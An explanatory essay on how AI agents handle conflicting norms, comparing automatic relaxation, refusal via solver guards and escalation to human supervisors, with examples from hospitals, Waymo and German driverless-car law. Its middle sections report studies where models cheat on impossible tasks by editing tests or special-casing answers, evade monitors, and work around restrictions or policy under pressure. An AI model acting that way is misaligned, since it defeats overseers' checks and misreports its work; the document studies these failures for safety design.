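| Pairwise ranking | 100% | 12.5% |
| Global weighting | 100% | 40.0% |
| Local weighting | 85% | 55.0% |

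The method that most often failed to restore feasibility was also the best at relaxing the right requirement. The solver-style and greedy methods did worse than chance, since picking one of the four requirements at random would be right about a quarter of the time. This is partly because an agent sometimes missed a requirement in the conversation and never noticed the conflict. But the solver-style method noticed the conflict and dropped a requirement in 95% of these searches, so it scored low mostly because it chose the wrong one.

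Across all the tests and three small language models, the solver-style method always ended with a feasible search but dropped the right requirement in only 0% to 22% of cases. This shows that the core contributes little to choosing which requirement to drop when nobody can object. The tests do not fully evaluate Hao and colleagues' loop, in which a traveller can refuse a suggestion and explain why.

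When only one deletion could restore feasibility, trying each in turn would find it. In those cases, the greedy search with Gemma-2-9B dropped the right requirement 61% of the time, compared with 20% when any deletion would work. Kurmaz also tried local weighting with the greedy search as a fallback. The fallback eliminated the infeasible outcomes but barely changed the share of correct relaxations. An agent can therefore become much better at finding a feasible plan without becoming better at choosing which norm to give up.

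Kurmaz next trained Qwen3-8B on part of the benchmark, first with examples of good answers and then with pairs of better and worse repairs. On the remaining searches, local weighting recommended the buyer's best car in 48% of cases, up from 36% before training. Global weighting dropped the right requirement in 56%, up from 40%. The test set held only about 25 searches, so the difference between 56% for global weighting and 52% for local weighting is a single search. Before training, Qwen3-8B with global weighting had reached 66% in some of the full benchmark's settings, so even this small model can score above 56%.

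All the tested models had eight or nine billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about what the strongest current models could do. The standard is also simpler than real life, because the hidden weights always make one answer correct, while a real buyer may have no settled ranking or may change it during the conversation. A patient whose record is at stake may be unconscious, and the daughter, the surgeon and the hospital may each choose to give up a different norm.

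### Different exceptions from different models

If the written norms settled how to judge a conflict, competent language models would mostly agree about it. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested this for model specifications, the documents in which companies describe how their language models should behave. They drew pairs of values from a list of 3,307 and had language models write requests that put the two values in conflict. One example asks for a paragraph promising a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve its costs.

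Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 such requests. Another language model scored each answer from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly in favour). At least two models differed markedly in over 220,000 cases, and most of the models diverged widely in more than 70,000. For example, Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, while OpenAI's models and Grok favoured efficiency.

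The totals do not show how often models disagree in ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues designed the requests to force a choice. Models from different companies also follow different specifications, so some disagreement is intended. The five OpenAI models are better evidence, since they share one published specification. Three language models judged whether the answers complied with that specification, and one of these judges, o3, was also among the five. Where the five disagreed most, a majority of the judges found all five answers noncompliant in 9.7% of cases, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least.

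Some of these cases involved infeasible norm sets written in ordinary language. Under one principle, the models had to assume good intentions, while others restricted dangerous information. When a request was risky in general but might have come from a genuine researcher, no answer complied fully, because helping violated the restrictions and refusing violated the principle of assuming good intentions. In other cases, the specification was too loose to separate good answers from poor ones. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all the models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some offered safer ways to protect oneself and others offered nothing, yet the judges rated all the answers as compliant.

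Any two judges agreed on compliance in only 68% to 77% of cases, and Zhang and colleagues traced most of the disagreements to different readings of the principles. Using a second language model to check the first one's exceptions may therefore add another interpretation without settling which is right.

Some of this discretion is exercised before a model is deployed. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that when principles conflict, the annotators and algorithms that rank answers during training also have to choose between them. If a hospital replaced its language model, its agent could therefore wake the daughter where the old one would have sent the record without consent, even though nobody had changed a norm, a weight or a ranking.

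## Refusing to act when no compliant plan exists

A hospital that dislikes such unpredictability can have its agent take no action when no plan satisfies every norm. The agent then reports that it has no compliant plan and leaves the norms unchanged.

The main argument for refusal is that patients can rely on it. If a guard accepts only plans that satisfy every norm, and the formulas are right, a patient who has withheld consent knows that the agent will not send the record. If the guard relaxes norms when they conflict, the patient knows only that the agent will not send the record unless some other norm outweighs consent that night.

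Relaxation also gives people a reason to invent conflicts. Under the hospital's weights, anybody who wants a record can claim to be a surgeon with an operation at six, and the agent will send the record if it believes the claim. An agent that refuses to act when no compliant plan exists would send nothing.

People also pressure agents when no norms conflict. Kamath and colleagues describe a test case in which a customer who paid by credit card wants the refund sent to a PayPal account. The shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The customer is scripted to call this unacceptable, threaten a complaint and avoid being passed to a human. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send the money to PayPal even though the policy was in its instructions. With Agent-C checking its calls, the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

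A refusal can also help the hospital fix its norms. If the agent refuses because a solver has proved that no compliant plan exists for an unconscious patient at night, the hospital learns of the problem and can write an exception. It would not learn of it if the agent quietly sent the record. But the hospital could also find the problem in a log of every norm the agent relaxed, so this is a reason to report conflicts more than a reason to refuse to act.

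### Default denial and reported contradictions

Authorization languages offer the simplest form of refusal. Their policies determine whether a user or program may perform an action on a resource. In Cedar, an open-source language from AWS, each policy either permits or forbids certain requests. Cedar denies a request if any policy forbids it, even if others permit it, and also if no policy applies.

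Cedar therefore always returns a decision, even when its policies contradict each other. If the hospital permits its agent to send records to surgeons and forbids sending any record without consent, Cedar denies the request at eleven at night. But Cedar evaluates one request at a time and its policies cannot require an agent to act, so the denial includes no warning that the office is about to break D.

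Other systems treat a contradiction as a fault for people to repair. AWS's checker for language models' statements can return "impossible" when a policy contradicts itself, rather than choosing between the conflicting rules. *KONT* (Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh, 2017) compares sets of norms for hospitals and excludes any set that authorizes an action under conditions that also trigger a ban on it. Reporting a contradiction makes someone review the norms, whereas under Cedar's precedence rule it can remain for years because every request still gets an answer.

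### What Soteria proves about a plan

To check every path through a plan, Soteria builds a formula Σ(s) for each state s of the plan. The formula describes every combination of values the plan's variables could have there. Each tool has a contract, which consists of a condition on its inputs and a promise about its results. If the plan calls tool a from state s under the branch condition g, the verifier has to prove

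Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ Pₐ,

where Pₐ is the tool's condition on its inputs. To show that the plan never gets stuck, it proves that Σ(s) is satisfiable and that Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ, so at least one of the n branches out of the state is always open. In the plan for cancelling a flight, one branch covers bookings made within the last 24 hours and the other covers older ones, so the plan always has a way forward.

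To check policies, the verifier logs each relevant call with its position, inputs and result. It also tracks which tools' results went into each variable, so it can check a rule such as "the refund amount must come from the reservation". The log must satisfy every policy formula at every end point of the plan.

These end points include both states where the agent has finished the task and halting states, where it gives up because it cannot proceed safely. A fully verified plan therefore complies with the policies even when the agent gives up. For example, one rule in the tests requires an agent that writes a file to read it back afterwards. A plan that could halt between the write and the read would fail verification.

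He et al. give the planner eight retries to repair a rejected plan. In one airline test with GPT-5.4-mini, the planner produced a verified plan in 65 of 68 planning turns. When it had to write each plan in one piece, without a library of verified parts, it succeeded in 38 of 60.

If every attempt fails, Soteria normally runs a partly verified plan under its monitor and warns the language model about the rules it could not verify. A separate strict mode, meant for high-stakes work, runs only fully verified plans and limits the agent to the calls that the plan allows at that point.

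The normal mode loses part of the advantage of checking plans in advance. An agent might complete an irreversible first step and then find that the monitor blocks the second. He and colleagues criticise guards that check calls only as they come for this same weakness. Strict mode avoids it, but a refusal means only that the planner found no verifiable plan, and the agent should report it in those words.

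Refusing bad plans need not reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. With Claude Opus 4.6 on the airline tasks, Soteria completed 88% without a violation, compared with 56% for the next-best guard. The verified plan also gives the agent steps to follow after a blocked call, which probably explains much of the gain.

An agent can also comply fully while completing very few tasks. On a harder set of file and document tasks, none of the four models completed more than 18.6% under Soteria. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 9.3%; without a guard it completed 16.3%, but only 4.7% were free of violations.

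### Refusal in the records office

If the hospital makes D, C, L and Q all hard constraints, the solver returns "unsatisfiable" and the agent refuses. The record then does not arrive in time for the operation, and the office has broken D. Refusing is the plan called "wait", which comes last under both the hospital's weights and the ranking that puts D first.

Refusing therefore relaxes a norm too, since it corresponds to the correction set {D}. A hospital whose agent always refuses in effect ranks its prohibitions above its duties, even if its committee never discussed that ranking. The ranking may be right for an agent that sends marketing emails, where little depends on any one message, but in the hospital it may mean that a surgeon operates without knowing the patient's allergies.

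Kafalı and colleagues model a similar hospital emergency. A physician may open a patient's record if the patient has consented, and patients may give consent. These norms normally let the physician open the record, but unconscious patients cannot consent, so in the emergency the physician has no permitted way to open it.

In their model, blocking the physician can lead to violations of two kinds of norm. A physician has a commitment to operate in an emergency, and violates it by failing to operate. The hospital is accountable for an authorization, and violates it if a guard wrongly denies access to a physician who meets the conditions.

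Some refusals reveal norms that designers can improve without reducing safety. Kafalı and colleagues imagine a hospital that lets physicians operate only after they log in to its own system, so volunteers from elsewhere can't help during a disaster. A central register of credentials would let those physicians operate, and the hospital could still ban anyone without credentials from opening records. Other changes involve a tradeoff. Accepting physicians from abroad brings in more help, but the hospital may find it hard to hold them accountable.

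The harm from refusing also depends on how much work the agent stops. Suppose the office has to send a second patient's record the same night, with consent on file. If the solver searches for a single plan covering both patients, the conflict over the first record makes the whole problem infeasible, and the agent sends neither. If the guard checks each request separately, the second record goes out on time. Designers can use the minimal cores to limit a refusal this way, because every core here concerns only the first patient.

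### Refusing at the start, halfway or in a safe state

An agent that has begun a task cannot always return to where it started, so designers can prepare a safe state, which the agent can reach and remain in without doing further harm. For example, a driverless car might pull over and park. German law requires such vehicles to stop and ask for help in some conflicts. The table shows how the options apply to the records office.

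| Where the agent stops | What the agent does | When stopping breaks an obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Before starting | Sends nothing and telephones nobody | A duty has a deadline, as D has |
| Halfway | Sends the list of medicines but not the list of allergies | An earlier step created a duty that is still outstanding |
| In a safe state | Tells the surgeons that the record is incomplete and closes the request | A duty still requires action, or the way to the safe state breaks a norm |

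Stopping halfway can be worse than finishing or never starting. For example, if surgeons receive a partial patient record and mistake it for a complete one, they may give the patient a drug that causes an allergic reaction. With no record, they would know to ask about allergies or test for them.

Soteria also aborts in the middle of a plan if a tool returns a result that its contract rules out. This is sensible because the proof relied on that contract, so the next step might rest on a false assumption. But the verifier checked the policies only at the plan's end points, so the abort can leave a duty unfulfilled, such as reading back a file the agent has just written.

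A designer can reduce this risk by requiring every step to leave a compliant route to a safe state. The solver checks for such a route before each action, and the agent refuses the action if none would remain. In the records office, the agent would send the first part of the record only if it could still tell the surgeons that the rest was missing.

Stopping in a safe state works only while that state remains safe. A parked car can block an ambulance, and an agent that deletes a partial file to restore the earlier situation may break a rule on keeping records. An agent with a duty to act may have no safe state, because every way of stopping breaks the duty.

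### Whether language models stop

When a guard blocks a call, the language model decides what to try next, so it matters whether models accept that a task is impossible. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested this by changing the tests in existing programming tasks so that no honest solution could pass. In one version, a single test required an answer that contradicted the written description. In the other, two tests required different answers to the same question.

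Zhong and colleagues instructed the models to follow the description, leave the tests alone and, in the strict wording, stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any submission that passed all the tests must therefore have cheated. They discarded altered versions of the multi-file tasks that the original correct solution, or unchanged code, could still pass.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the multi-file tasks with one wrong test and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It cheated on only 2.9% of the short, single-function tasks with one wrong test. The next table shows how two changes to the set-up affected cheating on tasks with contradictory tests.

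| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict wording instead of loose | Single function | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict wording instead of loose | Single function | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Strict wording instead of loose | Multi-file | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Strict wording instead of loose | Multi-file | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to abort | Multi-file | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
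| Option to abort | Multi-file | o3 | 49% | 12% |

To abort, a model submitted a fixed phrase that flagged the task for a human and immediately ended the session. The strict wording already included an instruction to stop, but without the abort option, models had to continue for a set number of turns and received a report on each failed attempt. Some of the cheating may therefore have occurred because refusing did not end the session. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less with the option, so the lack of one does not explain all of the cheating.

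Letting models submit repeatedly and see their failures raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. A guard that rejects a plan and asks for another creates a similar loop. Its designers should give the model an explicit way to refuse, even though Zhong and colleagues found that this option slightly reduced success on the original, solvable tasks.

These were 2025 models, and newer ones may behave differently. But Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes related behaviour on real websites, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form when it should not have and getting around data access restrictions. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that most of the behaviours were what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task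 as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping.

Anthropic found that these cases had minimal real-world impact and is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. The cases show that instructing a model to stay within a restriction is not enough to ensure that it does, though they don't measure how often Claude stops when it should.

### What a solver guard adds and what it misses

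A solver guard blocks a forbidden call even when the model generates it to finish the task. In tests by Kamath and colleagues, Agent-C raised compliance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Both models also completed slightly more tasks within the policy.

Zhong and colleagues tested a single prohibition by making the test files read-only, which has the same effect as a hard constraint against changing them. This reduced cheating, especially by Claude Opus 4.1. On the multi-file tasks with contradictory tests, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder did more than 79% of their cheating by editing the tests.

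GPT-5 and o3 also cheated by writing code that detected a test and returned the expected answer, or that counted its own calls and returned a different answer to the same input the second time. A rule about file access does not prevent this, because the agent writes such code in files it has permission to edit. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also made the models worse at the original tasks.

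A guard's perfect score is not evidence of compliance with rules missing from its formulas. Soteria's monitor blocks every call that would violate a formula, so the number of violations counted using the same formulas should be zero. While auditing their results, He et al. corrected wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones, so the earlier formulas had not fully captured the policies.

Agent-C's refund rule has a similar gap. The written policy allows a refund to an existing gift card, but the published formula accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", without checking that the customer already has the card. The refund tool might check this itself.

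The guard also depends on receiving accurate facts. If a clerk enters consent that the patient never gave, the solver will approve sending the patient's record. And a model can get around a restriction through a series of permitted calls that nobody foresaw when writing the formulas.

A second language model can look for tricks that the formulas miss, but it will not catch them all. The monitors that Zhong and colleagues tested detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on single-function tasks and 42% to 65% on multi-file ones.

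## Handing the conflict to a person

When an agent refuses, the conflict remains, and the surgeons still need the record by six. Under escalation, before the agent acts, it passes the decision to someone with the authority to make exceptions to the hospital's norms.

### Why a person should decide

In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) argue that choosing which of two conflicting principles should yield is a moral choice, and that people should make it while the agent only carries it out. The people deciding should record which features of the case mattered and why, so that others can check their deliberation. They should also imagine that they don't know whether they will be the patient, the carer or somebody else. The philosopher John Rawls called this reasoning behind a "veil of ignorance", and it tends to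 favour whoever would end up worst off.

Townsend and colleagues doubt that fixed numbers or rankings can replace this judgement. A feature that matters greatly in one context may be irrelevant in another, so people cannot simply add up the points for and against. Even preventing harm should not always rank above respecting a person's wishes, because the harm may be negligible and the interference serious.

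The strongest argument for escalating to a person is that a person can have authority and be held answerable. A supervisor may have the power to waive the consent rule in an emergency, and the patient can later demand reasons and complain if they are poor. A solver that gives consent a weight of 5 has no such power, and the weight is the only reason available for its decision. Townsend and colleagues also argue that agents lack trained carers' understanding of context. That claim dates from early 2025 and weakens as models improve, but the argument from answerability holds however well the agent reasons.

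A person can also change the facts. *Explaining Goal Conflicts in Oversubscription Planning* (Eifler, 2025) describes a Mars rover that does not have enough energy to both photograph an ice field and sample a rock. The planner reports that one more unit of energy would make both possible. An agent in the records office could similarly report that if somebody opened the recorded line, telephoning the daughter would break only the ban on night calls.

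Townsend and colleagues work through an example in which a care robot has to give medicine to a patient who refuses it. People make most of the choices in advance, and the rules tell the robot what to do.

| Medicine | Situation | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | High urgency | Gives the medicine and calls support within a minute |
| Critical | Lower urgency | Does the same within two hours |
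| Not critical | Fewer than ten refusals in a row | Withholds the medicine and counts the refusal |
| Not critical | Ten refusals in a row | Calls support and resets the count |

With critical medicine, the robot acts and calls a person at about the same time, so only the last row is escalation in the strict sense. The formulas also differ from the choices they should carry out. The written rule allows the longer time limit for medicines of moderate or low urgency, but the formula allows it only when urgency is below medium, so the robot would have to give a medium-urgency medicine within a minute.

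Townsend and colleagues wrote these rules as an illustration and left interviews with doctors, nurses and carers to future work. They concede that their method cannot guarantee that people have thought of every exception. The robot therefore still needs a person to ask when it meets a case nobody foresaw.

### What the message has to contain

The supervisor may know nothing about the case beyond what is in the agent's message, so the message has to name the conflicting norms and list every minimal correction set with its consequences. It must also state how much time is left and what the agent will do if nobody answers.

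Suppose sending the record takes half an hour, and reaching the daughter and recording her consent takes another half hour. The message could then contain this table.

| Option | Norms given up | Consequences | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone the daughter, then send | L and Q | She is woken and discusses the patient on an unrecorded line; she may refuse or not answer | 5:00 |
| Send now | C | The surgeons have the record, but nobody has consented | 5:30 |
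| Wait until the morning | D | The surgeons operate without the patient's history | No limit |

A solver can work out which norms each option breaks, but somebody has to supply the consequences. These matter because breaking L and Q, the two rules on telephoning, is enough only if the daughter answers and agrees. If she refuses, the office has already broken both and still has to break C or D. But an early call leaves time to choose either of the other options, whereas the office cannot take back a record it has sent.

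Suppose the agent lists only the smallest correction sets, {C} and {D}. The supervisor sees a choice between the patient's privacy and safety, and will probably send the record. The agent has left out the call, the only option that would let the daughter decide, and she is the person who can give consent. The supervisor formally makes the decision, but whoever told the agent to list only the smallest sets has already ruled that option out.

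The agent's default when nobody answers is also a choice among norms. If the supervisor is asleep and the agent waits, it misses the chance to telephone at 5:00 or send the record at 5:30, and the office breaks D. The hospital could instead have the agent send the record at 5:30, which gives up C, or telephone at 5:00, which gives up L and Q. So with escalation, the hospital still has to decide which norms should yield on nights when nobody answers.

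When the agent asks also matters. A supervisor who first sees the message at 5:10 can no longer choose the call, even if the message describes it perfectly.

### How questions steer the answer

A complete list of options can be far too long to read, as it was in the family-planning task that Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues gave volunteers. One solution is to let people ask about the conflicts that interest them.

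An earlier user study in Eifler's thesis, with 100 crowdworkers in each of three planning domains, compared people who had such explanations of the conflicts with people who did not. Those with explanations were better at identifying trade-offs.

Fouilhé and colleagues therefore gave explanations to all participants and compared two ways of delivering them. One group, of 65, chose questions from a menu and received answers built from templates. The other group, of 66, could type their own questions or click suggested ones. The language model GPT-4.1-mini translated these questions into formal queries and turned the results into prose. Both groups' answers drew on the same computed conflicts and correction sets.

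Users could ask why a task is unsolvable and how to make it solvable. They could also ask four kinds of question about a goal that the current plan leaves unmet. The next table applies these four kinds to the records office, where the current plan is "send now" and the unmet norm is consent.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why is consent not satisfied? | It conflicts with D and L together, and with D and Q together |
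| What if we enforce consent? | The office can no longer keep both D and L, or both D and Q |
| Can we satisfy consent? | No |
| How can we satisfy consent? | Give up D, or give up both L and Q |

The answer to "Can we get consent?" is "no" because the question assumes that the plan must keep every norm it already satisfies. A supervisor who stops at that answer may miss the telephone call, which they would learn about by asking "How can we get consent?"

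In the study, the language model made people feel better informed without clearly improving their choices.

| Result | Language model | Menu |
|---|---|---|
| Average best score, out of 27 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Found the best set of goals | 10 of 66 | 9 of 65 |
| Average time | 13.9 minutes | 14.0 minutes |
| Average number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The difference in scores was not statistically significant, but the language-model group rated its explanations as significantly more helpful for improving plans and making the task easier. This group asked fewer questions, partly because one typed question could trigger several formal queries. Within the language-model group, but not the menu group, participants who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33). This does not prove that asking helped, since more motivated participants may both ask more and try harder.

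Fouilhé and colleagues added the suggested questions because people in a pilot study had struggled to think of their own. The language-model group took 61.7% of its questions from these suggestions. "Can" questions were by far the most common, possibly because the system often suggested asking whether the plan could achieve more goals while keeping the current ones. Whoever designs the suggestions therefore influences which trade-offs people hear about.

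The language model can mention alternatives that the user did not ask for, because it receives both the conflicts and the correction sets. Fouilhé and colleagues found that the model interpreted 91 of 100 sampled questions correctly, but did not measure whether its summaries of the answers were correct.

*IPEXCO*, in which Eifler and Fouilhé present the software behind the study, includes a sample conversation that shows how a correct answer can still steer someone. The system lists three conflicts, and the user asks whether one goal appears in all of them. The system names the delivery of grandma's groceries and confirms that dropping this goal would be enough to resolve all three.

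If those three are the only minimal conflicts, there are four other minimal correction sets. In one, the parent gives up sport and the requirement to shop before it, and grandma gets her groceries. This option never comes up in the conversation, although many parents might prefer it.

The volunteers knew how many points each goal was worth, but a hospital supervisor has no such score and will find it harder to notice that a better option is missing.

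### A driverless car that has to wait

German law applies escalation to driverless cars. The rules are in section 1e of the road traffic act, the Straßenverkehrsgesetz or StVG. The federal government's bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), sets out the procedure for a car that could continue only by breaking traffic law:

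1. The car puts itself into a minimal-risk state, which gives other people the greatest possible safety in that traffic situation.
2. It proposes manoeuvres for continuing the journey and sends the data needed to judge them.
3. A human technical supervisor decides whether to release the proposed manoeuvre.

The Library of Congress's (2021) summary of the act as passed confirms the duty to enter a minimal-risk state. The implementing ordinance from the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr (2022), which parliament amended in May 2026, still refers to these sections of the act.

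Suppose a broken-down vehicle blocks a lane bordered by a solid line. Halder and colleagues' planner would leave the lane without human approval. Under the German procedure, the car must stop and propose crossing the line, and it may cross only after the supervisor approves.

The obvious drawback is delay for the passengers and the traffic behind the stationary car. In its position paper on the legal framework, *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), Bitkom, the German digital industry association, objects to a related duty to remove a car in the minimal-risk state from the road immediately. It wants a workable interpretation in line with the rules for conventional vehicles.

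Defenders of escalation can reply that the law uses it only when the car can first reach a state where waiting is reasonably safe. When a collision is unavoidable, nobody has time to ask a supervisor, and the German government's bill prescribes a ranking instead. Protecting human life comes first, and if every option endangers somebody's life, the car may not weigh people by personal characteristics. The bill also requires the car to alert the supervisor with enough time to spare.

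This reply is convincing for slow conflicts. The records office has seven hours, and the volunteers in the family-planning study spent about 14 minutes on a much larger problem. But an agent that also faces fast conflicts needs weights or a ranking for those, so escalation can only be part of its method.

### When every agent asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In some cases, a car also asked a remote worker to confirm that it could proceed and waited at the junction for an answer.

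The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the requests for confirmation piled up, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that the taxis froze and caused traffic jams.

Waymo (2026) gave a more detailed account in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. Some signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level, and at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its ride service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended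 with the car driving on by itself.

That total overstates the effect of the backlog because it includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion and other people's erratic driving. The cars were also requesting confirmation that it was safe to proceed, rather than a decision about which of two conflicting rules to break. But an agent's request for a decision about a conflict would wait in the same kind of queue.

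The outage shows that staffing for the average number of requests is not enough, because one event can make every agent ask at once. Suppose a hospital supervisor needs five minutes per request and normally receives six an hour, which takes up half the supervisor's time and usually allows quick answers. If a telephone system failure raises this to 20 an hour, the supervisor answers 12 and the backlog grows by eight every hour. After three hours, 24 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait two hours. If the agents wait by default, many records may arrive late without anyone having decided to delay them.

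Waymo's main remedies were to warn staff earlier and reduce the number of requests. Staff now get an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. They can also mark an area as having a power cut, which gives every car there more context, so fewer requests are sent. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment and was revising them for a larger fleet. These changes reduce the backlog by settling part of the decision in rules written beforehand, instead of leaving it all to people at the time.

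Supporters of escalation can accept this and hand over only the conflicts that need a person. Rakow et al. (2025) propose that an agent's operating limits specify which value conflicts it may resolve and which require it to hand over control. Townsend and colleagues have a practical reason to want such limits, because they hope care robots will relieve an overstretched health service. A robot that called a nurse about every refusal would take up the time it was supposed to save. But someone still has to decide which conflicts the agent may resolve before anyone knows the details of the cases.

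Regulators could also require companies to prove they can handle a surge. In the Reuters report *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025), the automated-driving experts Philip Koopman and Missy Cummings call for additional permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size. Koopman warns that an earthquake would have been a more serious test.

By August 2026, Waymo was deploying its cars in 15 US cities, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that they kept encountering situations they had no script for. In November, several got stuck on flooded San Francisco streets during a storm and caused traffic jams. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the company again paused its service there. A fix for power cuts does not prepare a car for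 a flood, so reducing known kinds of requests cannot prevent every surge.

### Approval by habit

A supervisor who has approved a hundred sensible proposals may approve the next one without reading it. The agent then makes the choice, but the hospital's log records it as a human decision.

Evidence from these systems is indirect. The volunteers used suggested questions heavily, which shows that people readily take what a system offers, although a suggested question may also be the best one to ask. The travel planner of Hao and colleagues did best on international requests when the simulated traveller accepted everything, so a developer who measures only how often a system finds a feasible plan may see habitual approval as an improvement.

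German lawmakers changed the wording of the supervisor's duty. The original bill obliged the supervisor to release a manoeuvre once the car had displayed it and supplied enough data for an assessment. Read literally, this required approval whatever the assessment showed. The revised wording, found in a paper of the Bundesrat (2021), Germany's upper house, requires the supervisor to assess the manoeuvre as well as release it.

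Supervisors with a duty to assess may still not pay attention, but records can help enforce the duty. The Bundesregierung's bill requires the car's keeper to store the number and times of released manoeuvres and to give these data to the authorities on request. An auditor could look for supervisors who approve almost everything within seconds. The hospital could also require its supervisors to choose which norm to give up, with no option preselected, and to enter a reason. Both measures take time, which makes a backlog more likely during a surge.

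### Responsibility without control

A person may take the blame for a decision they had little control over. The German supervisor sees a scene through data from the car and decides on a manoeuvre the car has proposed. If the car leaves out a safer manoeuvre or misreports a cyclist's position, the supervisor may have no way to know. The supervisor in the records office is in the same position if the message leaves out the telephone call or arrives at 5:25.

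The bill also limits the supervisor's power. If a supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the car must reject it and enter the minimal-risk state. This sensibly protects against mistaken orders, but it means the supervisor can choose only among actions the car classifies as safe.

Defenders can answer that the law does not put the whole burden on the supervisor. The car has to provide data for judging its proposal, and the manufacturer has to offer training to the people who operate the system. Under the revised wording in the Bundesrat's paper, the car's keeper has to ensure that somebody carries out the supervisor's tasks, so a company that employs too few supervisors cannot blame every late answer on the person on duty.

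Townsend and colleagues can add that people exercise real control when they write the rules, with time to deliberate and hear from those affected. This is a good reply for conflicts somebody has foreseen. For unforeseen conflicts, the supervisor needs a message that includes every option, the authority to choose any of them, and enough time to ask questions. If the hospital doesn't provide these, much of the responsibility belongs to the people who designed the message and chose the default.

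## Whether automatic relaxation makes value choices nobody approved

The hospital's weighted agent sends an unconscious patient's record without consent because 5 is less than 6. Critics of automatic relaxation object to decisions made this way, and their charge amounts to an argument with four premises:

1. A system that relaxes one norm and keeps another favours one value over another.
2. Which norm it relaxes depends on details that look technical.
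3. The people responsible for the system did not approve the result.
4. The system does not report what it has done.

If the first three premises are true, the system makes value choices that nobody approved, and if the fourth is also true, nobody is likely to find out. The argument does not apply to every system that relaxes norms, but it is a serious objection if it applies to the designs that hospitals and car makers would use.

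### When breaking a norm favours a value

Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, argue that an agent deciding whether to break a norm should reason about the social and moral values that the norm serves. Its decision then depends on how it orders those values, an ordering they call an "audience". In their model, an objection defeats an argument only if the audience ranks the objection's value at least as high as the argument's.

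In the records office, the argument for sending the record is that the surgeons need it, and the objection is that the patient has not consented. The objection fails for an audience that ranks safety above privacy and succeeds for one with the opposite ranking, though neither audience has made a mistake in logic. A hospital that gives its agent fixed weights applies one audience's ranking to every case.

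Some relaxations involve no choice between values. If the only minimal correction set is an outdated ban on sending records by fax, the agent drops that ban because nothing else would help. Two norms can also protect the same value, as when four merchant ships need the same drone ship at once. The agent then chooses between people, who will mind that choice about as much. So the premise holds whenever there are at least two minimal correction sets and their norms protect different values or different people. The records office case has three, which put at risk the patient's privacy, the patient's safety and the daughter's night.

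The method of combining norms is also a moral choice. Engesser and Ciabattoni describe adding up weighted violations as "a sort of utilitarian perspective". A hospital that buys a planner with a MaxSAT solver may not realise that it has adopted a disputed ethical position.

### Edits that look like housekeeping

Like a count of broken norms, a weighted total is sensitive to redrafting. Three small edits change the result for the records agent.

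| Edit | Send now | Telephone first | Wait | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 6 | 8 | Send now |
| C becomes two clauses, each with weight 5 | 10 | 6 | 8 | Telephone first |
| L and Q become one norm with weight 4 | 5 | 4 | 8 | Telephone first |
| Q drops from 2 to 1 | 5 | 5 | 8 | Either of the first two |

An engineer could easily make the first edit while translating the consent rule. They might write "no record leaves without consent" as one clause and "no record leaves without an entry in the consent log" as another, then copy the weight of 5 to both. Sending the record tonight would break both clauses.

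Engesser and Ciabattoni's translation applies one penalty per norm, but their definitions allow a designer to list both a conditional norm and the obligation it produces, so one breach can incur two penalties. In their driverless car example, staying put breaks "move right if an emergency vehicle approaches", which has weight 1. If the designer also lists "moving right is obligatory" with weight 1, the penalty for staying rises to 2. This equals the worst-case penalty for moving right, so the two options tie, although staying was clearly better before the addition.

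In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) warn of the same fault in the scores used to train driverless cars. A score that penalises both collisions and repair costs counts a dented bumper twice. They suggest separating harm to people, harm to objects and repair costs, then deleting the duplicate.

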